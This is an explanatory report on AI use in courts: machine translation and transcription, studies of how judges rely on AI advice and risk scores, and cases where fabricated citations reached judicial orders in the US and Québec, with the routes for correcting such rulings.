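Judges who don't know the language of the lower court depend on a translation to learn what happened there. In October 2025, two justices of India's Supreme Court hearing a civil appeal complained about the English version of the trial court's judgment. They wrote, in a passage reproduced in Daksha Legal's *In matters of law, words are of indispensable importance* (2025), that appeal courts need the true meaning of the original because every word and comma affects how they understand the matter. Another bench had made a similar complaint that March. The justices didn't say that a machine had produced the translation, and people made bad translations long before AI, but AI makes it easy to produce many more of them.

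The court in Orange County, California, started its AI translation with Spanish and Vietnamese, the languages its users need most. It adapted a commercial product to legal vocabulary and hired certified translators and interpreters to check the output. The State Justice Institute, which funds projects in state courts, credits this combination with better accuracy, lower costs and faster cases. The results don't show how well the software would work without human checkers.

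Elsewhere in the United States, courts have been slow to adopt machine translation. *Machine Translation*, NCSC's guidance for state courts (Spulak, 2025), reports a survey of state language programme managers. Only one of the eleven states that replied used the technology, and only for live English text and captions. The survey was small and addressed to state managers, so it could easily have missed local projects such as Orange County's.

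Spulak also found little measured evidence on legal text. One 2025 study of ChatGPT's translations of legal documents into Arabic found imprecise legal terms and trouble with long sentences made of many clauses, which left it unclear who was responsible for what. An older study tested Google Translate on hospital discharge instructions, which, like court papers, are full of specialist terms:

| Language | Accuracy, percent |
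|---|---|
| Spanish | 94 |
| Tagalog | 90 |
| Korean | 83 |
| Chinese | 82 |
| Farsi | 68 |
| Armenian | 55 |

If those rates held for a 50-sentence court order, the translation would contain about three wrong sentences in Spanish and more than twenty in Armenian. The study dates from 2021, and current models would very probably do better in all six languages. The gap between languages is likely to last longer, because developers train these systems largely on text from the web, where English dominates and some languages barely appear.

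Researchers have since turned to court decisions. *SwiLTra-Bench* (2025) tests legal translation in Switzerland, where the law exists in several languages. It compared the strongest models of the time with smaller ones trained further on legal translations. *TransLaw* (2025), a study of Hong Kong judgments, describes the Swiss results as unsatisfactory. Its system divides the work among several AI agents, gives them a glossary of Hong Kong legal terms and passes drafts back for revision. Professional translators who know Hong Kong law then rate the output. An earlier Hong Kong project, *Solving the Unsolvable* (2025), has people edit the model's drafts and uses their corrections to improve later ones.

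Human ratings of translations are worth the expense because the usual automatic scores measure how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference version. A long sentence that omits the word "not" still matches almost perfectly, so a system can score well even when it reverses the meaning of a court order.

Some translation mistakes add facts that the speaker did not state. Spanish speakers often leave out the pronoun, and Spulak notes that translation software tends to fill the gap with "he". If a witness says *llegó tarde*, meaning that someone arrived late, the English version may make it appear that the witness identified a man.

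### Live interpreting

Software that interprets speech has to recognise the words, translate them and then display or speak the result, and errors at each step carry into the next. Speech has no punctuation, and soft voices, accents and dialects make words harder to recognise. Spulak counts 23 national or regional forms of Spanish, but in May 2025 found only two, those of Spain and Mexico, listed for speech recognition on a Microsoft help page. A system that a court has bought for "Spanish" might therefore work less well for a Honduran witness than for a Mexican one.

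Spulak advises courts never to use machine translation to interpret in the courtroom. Outside it, staff may use the software for short, simple exchanges, such as telling someone where the bathroom is. Even directions can be risky, because a person who goes to the wrong courtroom after a mistranslation may lose the case by default. Software may draft translations of forms, instructions and transcripts if a professional legal translator reviews them. Spulak also wants courts to tell people when a text is machine-translated, get their consent before using the software in person, keep its input and output, and set up a complaints procedure. Since 2011 the US Department of Justice has likewise discouraged unreviewed machine translation, even with a disclaimer.

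Professional bodies take a similar view. The American Translators Association, which represents translators and interpreters, regards free translation software as a way to get the gist of a text. The SAFE-AI Task Force, which writes guidelines for AI in interpreting, would let people accept or refuse an AI interpreter and switch to a human one at any time. Both groups speak for people whose jobs are at stake, but their advice matches what a cautious court would want. The right to switch would be of little use, however, in a courthouse with no human interpreter available.

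The EU's Court of Justice, for all its translation software, still staffs its hearings with people. It deployed 418 conference interpreters in 2025.

### Transcripts

India has gone furthest in using software to transcribe testimony. Judges in the state of Kerala used to write out witnesses' answers themselves or dictate them to a typist, according to Bar and Bench's *Kerala High Court mandates all courts in State to adopt AI tool* (2025). In February 2025 four trial courts began testing Adalat.AI, a speech-to-text program. One of them handles cases of sexual violence against women and children, Onmanorama (2025) reported. The High Court then required all the state's trial courts to use the program for witness testimony from 1 November 2025. Signed transcripts go into the courts' case management system, according to Lokmat Times' *Kerala HC goes digital, AI set to transform court processes*.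 The High Court also warns in its guidelines that most AI tools produce erroneous results, according to the Indian fact-checking and news site BOOM.

There is a good case for Kerala's decision. Ferrari and colleagues put the backlog in India's lower courts at 40 million cases, and hearings move slowly when everyone has to wait for a typist. Judges also reword witnesses' answers as they dictate them, so software that captures the witness's own words could produce a more faithful record. But a dictating judge at least understood the answer, while software can type a plausible sentence that the witness never spoke. The main safeguard is the signature, which only works if somebody reads the text closely while they still remember the testimony.

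The Supreme Court of India uses speech recognition to transcribe lawyers' arguments almost as they speak. It began with major constitutional cases and increasingly does this on ordinary hearing days, and people check the final text. Errors in these transcripts are less serious than errors in testimony, because arguments are not evidence. Indian judges can also dictate orders to a program called ASR-SHRUTI, which is safer still because they know what they meant to say. The Press Information Bureau says that the Supreme Court's system is trained on legal vocabulary and accents, but it gives no error rates, either overall or for different groups of speakers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the system transcribes some groups less accurately than others.

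### Why a wrong word is harder to catch than a fake case

A mistranslation is harder to catch than a made-up case, because finding it takes the original and a good knowledge of both languages. Often the witness is the only person in the room who knows what they said, and they can't read the English record. Anyone with a legal database can discover in a minute that a case does not exist, and the other side has every reason to look.

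A man describing a police interview might say in Spanish, *Me dijo que no podía irme* ("He told me I couldn't leave"). If the software moves one word, the sentence becomes *No me dijo que podía irme* ("He didn't tell me I could leave"). American police must warn suspects of their rights before questioning them in custody, and prosecutors generally can't use answers given without the warning to prove guilt. Custody depends largely on whether a reasonable person would have felt free to go. An order to stay is strong evidence of custody, while an officer's silence on the subject is much weaker evidence, so the error could decide whether a jury hears a confession.

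A good current model would probably translate either sentence correctly from clean text. The risk is greater when it works from a noisy recording and the speech recogniser has already put the "no" in the wrong place. Both English sentences are grammatical and fit the story, so the judge has no reason to question the translation, and automation bias may make the judge even less likely to do so. On appeal, the judges work from the written record and ordinarily defer to the trial court's findings of fact. Unless the court kept the audio and someone objects in time, the mistranslation is treated as the witness's testimony.

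NCSC staff saw how long such errors can go unnoticed when they observed a court's machine translation pilot. The software routinely translated "court" as a place to play sports. This confused the public, and employees didn't understand why because none of them spoke the output language. The American Translators Association warns that a reader of machine translation who doesn't know both languages "will never know if it guessed correctly".

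### What courts do without AI

Human interpreters and translators are scarce, as Spulak acknowledges in the National Center for State Courts' *Navigating AI in court translation*. In August 2026 CRLA (2026), a legal aid organisation for rural Californians, told the state's Judicial Council that courts were still leaving some people to find their own interpreters, who could be friends or relatives, and that people missed information in remote hearings because of poor sound and a set-up that required two devices. Belgium's highest ordinary court, the Court of Cassation, stopped routinely translating its rulings in full between French and Dutch in 2025 because of a backlog, according to The Brussels Times' *Court suspends the full translation of all its judgments*. It translates a ruling in full only if the chamber concerned asks for it, and otherwise readers get a summary and keywords.

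For Belgium's problem, machine translation looks like a clear improvement. A labelled draft translation beside the authoritative original gives readers more than a summary does, and bilingual lawyers can report mistakes. Hearings are a harder case. A relative who interprets may leave things out, take sides or not know the legal terms, and a good system might well do better for a common language. Spulak's ban on courtroom use makes most sense where a qualified interpreter can come within a week. Someone in jail who speaks a rare language may have to wait a month, but the software is also likely to be worst in that language.

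## How AI advice changes judges' decisions

Whether a mistake in an AI memo, summary or translation harms anyone depends on what the judge does with it. Courts usually defend their use of AI by saying that a person checks the output and makes the decision, and the public seems to find this reassuring. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to rate the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants saw machine adjudication as less fair than human judging, but a human reviewer with the final say can close the gap. These ratings don't measure how many errors the reviewer catches.

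### Four ways to mishandle a memo

Suppose an AI memo recommends dismissing a worker's lawsuit because it was filed five days late, but the complaint in the same file shows that the worker filed on time. A judge shows automation bias by seeing the date in the complaint and trusting the memo anyway, or by never opening the complaint because the software has already counted the days.

Anchoring can affect even judges who don't trust the AI. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, define it as over-relying on the first piece of information received and adjusting from there. For example, if an AI's draft order awards $60,000 in lawyers' fees, a judge may find this too high and cut it to $50,000, even though the same judge would have awarded $30,000 after starting from the bills.

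A judge with forty motions to decide by Friday may know that an AI memo could be wrong and follow it anyway. This deference comes from lack of time, and another hour would prevent it. The opposite mistake is undue rejection. A judge who found a fake case in last month's memo may ignore this month's correct warning that a higher court has overruled a precedent.

Judges may agree with an AI tool because they trust it too much, are anchored by its advice or are in a hurry, but also because they checked the advice carefully and found nothing wrong. A high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show which of these happened. The reason matters because the remedies differ. Giving judges more time won't necessarily remove anchoring, and warning them about AI errors could reduce misplaced trust but lead them to wrongly reject advice more often.

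### Risk scores in real courtrooms

The best evidence from real cases concerns risk assessment tools. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, turns nine facts about a defendant into scores for judges deciding on pretrial release. In its 2016 Loomis ruling, Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider risk scores at sentencing, as long as the score does not determine the sentence.

Virginia introduced a risk assessment tool for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges responded to the tool, but they detected no gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. In the paper's 2019 version, they reported that people with higher scores received longer sentences and people with lower scores shorter ones, and that judges appeared to use the scores less over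 time. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a separate analysis of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions. The tool's recommendation made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16 percent for drug crimes, 11 percent for fraud and 6 percent for larceny, but racial bias persisted. The two analyses are compatible if judges were harsher to high scorers and more lenient to low scorers.

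Virginia's judges often overrode the tool, and in consistent ways. *Man and Machine*, a review of this research by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), reports that the defendant's age, marital status and employment predicted more leniency than the tool advised, while Black defendants received longer sentences. Stevenson and Doleac simulated judges always following the advice and found that sentences would have been shorter, fewer people would have gone to prison, and reoffending would have been slightly higher. By the legislature's own goal, then, the overrides made things worse. But the simulation assumes that the people whom judges locked up would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, which would be wrong if judges noticed warning signs that the score leaves out.

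Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues ran the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court, with 1,891 cases. Judges saw the Public Safety Assessment in some cases and not in others, and when they saw it they followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time. They might have made many of the same decisions without the score, so the 70 percent doesn't measure its influence. Judges made errors in predicting reoffending about as often with the score as without it, for men and women and across racial groups. The tool's recommendations would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than judges did when deciding alone. Judges seem to have kept the tool from making decisions worse by overriding it in the other 30 percent of cases.

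Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that only some did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct. The sample is small, but the results suggest that discretion helps when a judge has relevant information that the algorithm lacks.

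Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the effects of risk scores have been modest at most and that the evidence does not show over-reliance. That is a fair reading of the American research, but officials elsewhere behave differently. Agudo and colleagues report that officials in Catalonia who use RisCanvi, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, disagree with it only 3.2 percent of the time. Yet only 18 percent of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend, a figure the officials do not see when they use the tool.

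The null result may also depend partly on how the trial was designed. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) treats a judge's responsiveness to a score as something the experiment can change, for instance through how it assigns scores to cases. Judges who see scores in only some cases may respond to them differently from judges who see one in every case.

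The main reason for caution is that the effects of risk scores are a poor guide to the effects of AI memos. A bail judge can form a view from the charge and the defendant's record without the score, but a judge who reads an AI memo instead of the briefs has no separate view to compare it with.

### Generative AI in Pakistan's courts

The largest experiment with generative AI in courts took place in Pakistan, where trial judges have heavy caseloads and little help with research or drafting. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and connected to about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes. (It is unrelated to the article of that name by Ferrari and colleagues.) The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 judges to three groups: 1,197 got the tool and a course on using it, 180 got the tool and a general course on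 law and technology, and 182 got only the general course.

Judges who took the course on the tool sent about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 for judges who had the tool but took the general course. The researchers then compared court districts with more and fewer trained judges. A district at the median, where about a fifth of judges had the tool and the training, closed roughly 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3 percent. Appeals per closed case barely changed.

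The result is encouraging but surprisingly large. If a fifth of a district's judges produced the whole increase, each closed about 31 percent more cases. The average judge in the experiment decided 115 cases a month, so that would be about 36 extra cases a month with the help of some 22 prompts. Some of the increase may have another cause, especially since the court records cover whole districts and only one year after the training.

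The chat logs are more useful for assessing how much judges rely on AI. In nearly 60 percent of prompts, judges asked for information about law or procedure. In about a fifth, they had already decided the outcome and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, they handed over part of the judging by asking which decision was right or telling the tool to write reasoning or orders with little input from them.

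The experiment cannot show whether judges accepted bad advice, because the researchers did not plant errors in the tool's answers. Reversals on appeal are a weak substitute, since losing parties may lack the money to appeal or not notice the mistake, and the researchers will not know for years how many rulings higher courts reverse. They also had a GPT model compare opinions that each judge wrote before and after the training. It chose the later opinion in about 59 percent of comparisons for trained judges and 42 percent for judges without the tool. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices about 71 percent of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. Still, a model may favour prose that another model has polished.

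### Default judgments in Los Angeles

A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff made because the defendant never responded. Defendants respond in only 6 percent of debt collection cases in the Los Angeles County Superior Court, so the court's own check is often their only protection. The court's research attorneys have about four minutes for each file, and files average 55 pages.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 default judgments won by companies that buy unpaid debts. In 4 percent, a serious defect, such as an expired deadline for suing, should have prevented the judgment. In 10 percent the court should have reduced the amount, and 32 percent contained errors that the company should have corrected before judgment. A random sample of 92 requests included six with defects serious enough for rejection,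 but the court, deferring to the companies for lack of time, had granted all 92 without any AI involved.

The researchers worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build an assistant on GPT-4.1, a model that OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger ones. For each legal requirement, the assistant recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and links to the passages it relied on. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had them review 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Those with the assistant were 25.9 percent faster, and the share of requirements they judged correctly was 5.3 percentage points higher.

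The approximate counts below show where the improvement came from. They are calculated from the published rates for the five requirements that had defects. The students made 204 case reviews in each group.

| Requirement | Defects | Caught without AI | Caught with AI | Wrongly rejected without AI | Wrongly rejected with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and deadline for suing | 32 | 29 | 31 | 42 | 23 |
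| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 9 |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 18 |
| Balance owed | 14 | 11 | 12 | 26 | 9 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| Total | 89 | 67 | 75 | 128 | 70 |

Most of the gain came from students rejecting fewer valid items. They also caught more defects, but six of the eight extra catches involved a single requirement. The court has the opposite problem of rejecting almost nothing. The study is therefore good evidence that the assistant saves time and prevents unjustified objections, but weaker evidence that it would protect people who don't defend themselves. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that the students were more willing to reject items than the court is, and suggest that the assistant might help more with finding defects if reviewers had only four minutes.

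Some students who used the AI assistant accepted wrong recommendations on points that students without it got right, although they caught most of its mistakes. On most requirements, students with the assistant were more accurate than either the assistant or the other students alone. Courts would want this result, but it came from a task with a checklist and answers that a reader can confirm in the file, and a memo on whether a search was reasonable has neither.

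### Law students and AI memos

Memo-writing experiments come closer to chambers work, but most measure the quality of the finished work rather than whether people catch the AI's errors. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested two AI tools with 127 law students. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, deepened the students' analysis, and Vincent AI, a legal research product, improved their work without adding hallucinations.

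In a later trial at Minnesota, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, about 100 students wrote and revised a legal memo in stages. One group used AI from the start, while the other worked mostly without it until the last stage. AI improved the students' summaries of the legal sources by 50 to 70 percent. In the next stage, when nobody could use AI, students who had used it earlier still did better. Early help evidently gave them a better grasp of the material, which is evidence against the fear that relying on AI always replaces thought.

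In the last stage, every student used AI to revise their memo. Weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got worse. In the American Arbitration Association podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Daniel Schwarcz, who worked on both trials, named fatigue, time pressure and over-deference as possible reasons. A judge who asks AI to polish a good draft runs the same risk, even though the judge formed a view first.

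### What ordinary people catch

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check an AI's work, an experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, along with greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from them. The researchers had actually chosen the figures and planted the errors themselves, so they knew exactly which errors participants missed.

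Participants caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31 percent of mistakes they had to understand a rule to see. Judges know the law far better than these participants knew emissions accounting, so the percentages won't carry over to judges, but the order probably will. A wrong date in a memo is easier to spot than a real precedent that doesn't apply because its facts were different.

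People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, and neither did starting with three correct or three wrong figures.

There is also some evidence that AI advice is persuasive in itself. In experiments by Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2025), people were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than on a lawyer's. Judges are much harder to impress than the public, but anyone who reads quickly can miss a weak argument in a fluent memo.

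### What happens when errors become rare

An invented example shows how much depends on the reviewer. Suppose an AI tool writes 100 memos and 5 of them contain a serious flaw. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of the flaws lets 1 through, and one who catches 40 percent lets 3 through. If the tool improves, the number of flaws falls, but the reviewer may also relax:

| Flawed memos in 100 | Share of flaws caught | Flaws that get through |
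|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 1 |
| 5 | 40% | 3 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 40% | 1.2 |

The number of flawed memos that get past a reviewer equals the number of flawed memos multiplied by the share the reviewer misses. If a tool cuts its flawed memos from 5 to 2 but the reviewer's catch rate drops from 80 to 40 percent, the number that get through rises from an average of 1 to 1.2, leaving litigants slightly worse off.

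The catch rate could fall even if reviewers stay just as careful, because improvements to a tool tend to remove its obvious errors first. Suppose four of the five flaws are like Beck and colleagues' swapped digits and one is a misapplied rule. At the rates they measured, a reviewer would catch about 3.6 of the five, or 72 percent. Once the tool stops swapping digits, the same reviewer would catch only 31 percent of what remains. Litigants still benefit, since the expected number of missed flaws falls from 1.4 to 0.7, but a court that relied on the old catch rate would underestimate how many flaws still get through.

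Reviewers also have good reasons to become less careful. If a judge objects to 80 percent of flawed memos and 10 percent of sound ones, about three in ten objections are justified when 5 memos in 100 are flawed, but only about one in thirteen when 1 in 100 is. A judge who keeps finding that the memo was right will reasonably object less often, and is then less likely to object to the next flawed one.

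The evidence is mixed on whether judges come to rely more on AI advice over time. Virginia's judges used risk scores less over time. Beck and colleagues found no effect from an error-free start, but seeing three correct figures is a poor model of receiving accurate memos for a year. They also cite earlier research in which people relied more on a system, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Judges who start using AI memos now, when the tools are good and improving, will mostly see the strengths first.

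### Which remedies work

**Deciding first.** Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to judge the guilt of defendants in three criminal cases from witness statements. A fictitious AI system assessed each case and was wrong about the last one. In that case, 66 percent of those who gave their verdict before seeing the AI's were right, against 37 percent of those who saw the AI's first. Seeing the advice first helped when the AI was right. In the other two cases, 63 percent of those who saw it first judged both correctly, against 35 percent of those who had not yet seen it.

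But the advantage of deciding first mostly disappeared once people saw the wrong advice. When they could confirm or change the AI's verdict, 43 percent of those who had decided first gave the right answer, against 34 percent of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 25 of the 150 people endorsed the wrong verdict. Another 67 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt, which is consistent with anchoring, in which advice pulls people part of the way toward it.

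Another drawback of deciding first is that people defend their earlier decisions, even against good advice. Legal Cheek's *How to hack a judge's brain with science* describes an experiment in which judges who had themselves denied a defendant bail were almost three times as likely to convict as those who learned that another judge had denied it. Deciding first also saves little time, because the judge still has to read the file. A modest version still seems worthwhile. The judge could read the briefs and write down a provisional ruling and the main reason for it before opening the memo.

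**Showing sources.** Worledge and colleagues built their assistant around links to evidence because earlier research found that free-text explanations can make people rely more on wrong recommendations, while evidence they can check tends to reduce that reliance. The links probably explain much of the time saved on tasks that involve searching pages for a date or a sum. They helped less with the chain of ownership of a debt, where students caught three of the six defects with or without AI. Links can only point to documents in the file, and the defect in a chain of ownership can be a missing document.

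**Forced verification.** Beck and colleagues required half their participants to type in the right figure whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong. These participants flagged fewer errors, presumably because accepting the figure was less work. They also changed fewer figures that were already right, so their overall accuracy was about the same, 68 against 66 percent. Court software similarly encourages agreement if a judge can approve a draft order with one click but has to rewrite it to disagree. It would be better to require the same effort either way, such as noting the page of the record that supports the decision.

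**Warnings and training.** General warnings about a program's accuracy seem to help little. Participants in one experiment that Agudo and colleagues describe were told that a program was right 68 percent of the time, and they rarely changed their predictions to match it. This kept them from following its mistakes but also from using its correct advice. Training on specific tasks is more promising. Pakistani judges who took the course on JudgeGPT used it more for editing and summarising and less for open legal questions, where errors are hard to spot. Whether they also became better at catching errors is unknown.

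### Unaided judges and human clerks

Defenders of AI in chambers have a strong reply, which is that judges make the same mistakes without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list experiments in which professional judges showed anchoring, hindsight and confirmation bias. One classic study found that judges relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation when they set bail, though judges say they weigh many factors. Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a predicted 75 percent risk of misconduct nearly as often as those with a 48 percent risk. In their simulation, an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people. Clerks' memos also anchor judges, and a hurried judge can defer to a clerk as easily as to a machine.

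The reply defeats any argument that compares AI with a perfect judge. In Los Angeles default cases, where a tired reviewer has four minutes and the court approves nearly everything, even a flawed assistant could be an improvement. But that doesn't make an AI memo as safe as a clerk's. A judge can ask a clerk how sure she is and learn over a year what she tends to get wrong. A clerk's blind spot also affects only one judge's cases, while a popular tool's can affect every court that uses it, including the appeals court that is supposed to catch the error.

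The two may also pull judges in different directions. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The judges were swayed by how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while GPT-4o followed precedent. Research at Bar-Ilan University similarly finds that language models, unlike people, do not balance legal rules against fairness. A judge who starts from an AI draft may therefore end up with a stricter reading of the law, which some litigants would welcome and others would not. The anchor isn't even stable, because the same model can reach different conclusions on the same facts, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?*

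*Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse 2026) starts from the premise that "the human judge in the loop can only do so much". The researchers worry that an AI clerk could introduce ideological bias into a case or be manipulated by the parties, and they test whether making the clerk reason through established legal doctrine would restrain it. This approach tries to improve the advice instead of relying on the judge to catch its flaws.

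None of these experiments gave sitting judges AI memos with known errors and counted how many errors they caught. Los Angeles could easily add this to its existing tests of Learned Hand, which use motions that judges have already decided. It could plant errors in some AI memos and some clerk-written ones, then compare how often judges notice them. Without such a test, a court that promises human review does not know whether its reviewers miss one flawed memo in five or one in three.

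## How AI errors reach rulings and how they are corrected

When a reviewer misses a misapplied rule in an AI memo, the resulting order looks like any other. Almost all the known failures involve invented material, which is much easier to expose, so they are a poor guide to how often AI misleads judges in subtler ways.

Some of these errors begin in chambers, when an intern or a law clerk takes them from a chatbot. Others begin in a lawyer's filing, which the judge then copies.

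### Two orders drafted in chambers

On June 30, 2025, Judge Julien Xavier Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Senator Grassley, who questioned both Neals and Judge Henry Wingate, listed the errors in the opinion in a letter to Neals (Grassley, 2025). The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that nobody had accused them of making, including a claim to have "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". It also attributed quotations to real court decisions that do not contain them. The errors that mattered most concerned earlier lawsuits that judges had dismissed, because the opinion said those judges had refused to dismiss them, and Neals was deciding that same question.

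The defendants' lawyers wrote to the court on July 22, three weeks after the opinion came out. The next day Neals ordered the clerk of court to remove the opinion from the docket, the official list of filings in a case. On August 19 he issued a new opinion that again refused to dismiss.

Neals (2025) explained in his reply that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or telling anyone. His chambers prohibited this, but he had told staff so only orally. Drafts normally go through several levels of review, including a citation-checking tool. This draft went onto the docket by mistake before any review.

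On July 20, three weeks after the CorMedix opinion, Wingate issued an order temporarily blocking a Mississippi law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, the order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties, misquoted the state law, referred to four people who do not appear in the case and made factual statements that the record did not support. Both sides noticed the errors, the Clarke County Tribune reported. Two days after the order, the state attorney general's office consulted the plaintiffs and asked for a correction, and Wingate replaced the order the next day.

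Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket. Perplexity looks up sources before it answers, but that evidently isn't enough to keep a draft accurate.

Writing one day apart, the two judges used identical words, each describing his order as "an early draft that had not gone through the standard review process". Neither mentioned whether he had read the draft himself, or how it came to be issued in his name. Two federal chambers issued unreviewed drafts within three weeks of each other, and the parties noticed because the drafts contained statements they knew to be false. Unreviewed drafts with less obvious mistakes may be issued more often than anyone knows.

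Neals put his ban on generative AI in writing and said he had strengthened his review process. Allison Goddard, the California magistrate judge who uses AI to look for invented cases, thinks judges should "run towards technology" instead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). She also points out that many interns learned to write with generative AI and may assume that chambers allow it. Interns can at least learn from a written ban that they may not use it.

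A second law clerk now reviews every draft before Wingate sees it, and his staff attach a Westlaw printout of each cited case to the final draft. This seems better than a ban, which works only if everyone obeys it, because it would catch a fake case from any source, including a lawyer's brief. But the printouts alone wouldn't have prevented the worst errors in his July order, which concerned the parties and the state law, so someone also has to compare each draft with the case file.

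### Errors copied from a party's filing

In the Georgia case *Shahid v. Esaam*, fake citations reached a ruling even though the judge's staff may not have used AI. Nimat Shahid asked a trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband should not have been allowed to notify her by publication, usually a notice in a newspaper. Her husband's lawyer opposed the request and cited cases that do not exist. The court denied the request in an order that included two of them (Freed, 2025, *Georgia Court Confronts Lawyer’s Apparent Use of AI*).

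A Georgia trial court issued an order citing cases that AI had likely made up, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025). The cases possibly came from a party's filing, and the lawyer who wrote that filing had apparently written the order too. Eugene Volokh, the law professor who runs the blog, estimated that American courts had received hundreds of filings with fake citations by then, but he had never before seen a court note that a judge had included one.

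The fake cases came to light on appeal, where the husband's lawyer cited more of them, including some to argue that the husband could recover his legal fees for the appeal. On June 30, 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order in *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025) and sent the case back for a new hearing. The court also penalised the lawyer $2,500, according to Mealey's *Georgia Court Imposes $2,500 Sanction After Fake Cites In Briefing* (2025).

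In June 2026 the same Georgia appeals court found a hallucinated mistake in another trial court's order, in *Henry County Schools v. Grant*. The plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted the order, and the appeals court called the episode "regrettable" (Berman, 2026, *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*).

An error in a brief or proposed order should be easier to stop than one made in chambers, because the other side can usually read the document before the judge rules. Nobody outside chambers sees a clerk's draft until it is binding. But an error in a proposed order can still get through if everyone relies on someone else to catch it, as when the judge trusts the lawyer who wrote the order and expects the opposing lawyer to object. Justice David Masuhara of British Columbia avoids this by asking lawyers for the full text of the decisions they cite, as he explained in National Magazine's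 *Where's the source for this?* A lawyer who has cited a nonexistent decision will discover the mistake when trying to print it out.

### A Québec judgment with an unknown source of error

In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported that a Québec Superior Court judgment for more than $120 million in a commercial fraud suit cited cases that do not exist. The defendants have appealed, alleging that the judge relied on invented decisions of the Supreme Court of Canada. According to National Magazine, nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI, though Lee (2026) states it as fact in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision Against You?*

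The parties could narrow down where the fake cases came from by searching the briefs for them. If a lawyer cited them first, the judge probably copied them. If they appear in no filing, they almost certainly came from chambers, though that wouldn't prove that a chatbot invented them. The defendants can win without settling this, because an appeals court can correct a judgment that misstates the law whether the mistake came from software or the judge.

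The report also added urgency to the work of Québec's courts, which in September 2026 jointly adopted guidelines restricting how judges use generative AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026).

### Ways to correct a ruling

These are the main routes in a civil case in a US federal court. State courts have similar ones with different deadlines.

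| Route | Who starts it | Time limit | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing and replacing an order | The judge, alone or at a party's request | Any time before final judgment | The same chambers writes the replacement |
| Motion to alter the judgment | A party | 28 days after judgment | The same judge normally decides it |
| Motion for relief because of a mistake | A party | A reasonable time, at most one year | The same judge normally decides it |
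| Appeal | The losing party | Usually 30 days after judgment | Most orders have to wait until the case ends |
| Conduct complaint | Anyone | None | It cannot change the ruling |

Neals and Wingate both withdrew their orders, which is the fastest way to correct such errors. The defendants realistically had to rely on the judges who made the mistakes, because a party ordinarily cannot appeal a refusal to dismiss, or a short-term emergency order like Wingate's, while the case is ongoing.

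Withdrawing a ruling can also hide what went wrong. Both judges removed their flawed orders from public view, and Grassley asked them to restore the originals. They refused because people, especially those without a lawyer, might cite a faulty ruling. Wingate added that a copy of his order is attached to a later motion and that the clerk's office keeps another. The Clarke County Tribune reported that the replacement order carried the original date, as if it were the first ruling. Wingate pointed to a docket entry recording the swap, and both accounts may be true. It would be simpler to leave the original on the docket and mark every page as withdrawn, which would warn readers and still let them see the court's errors.

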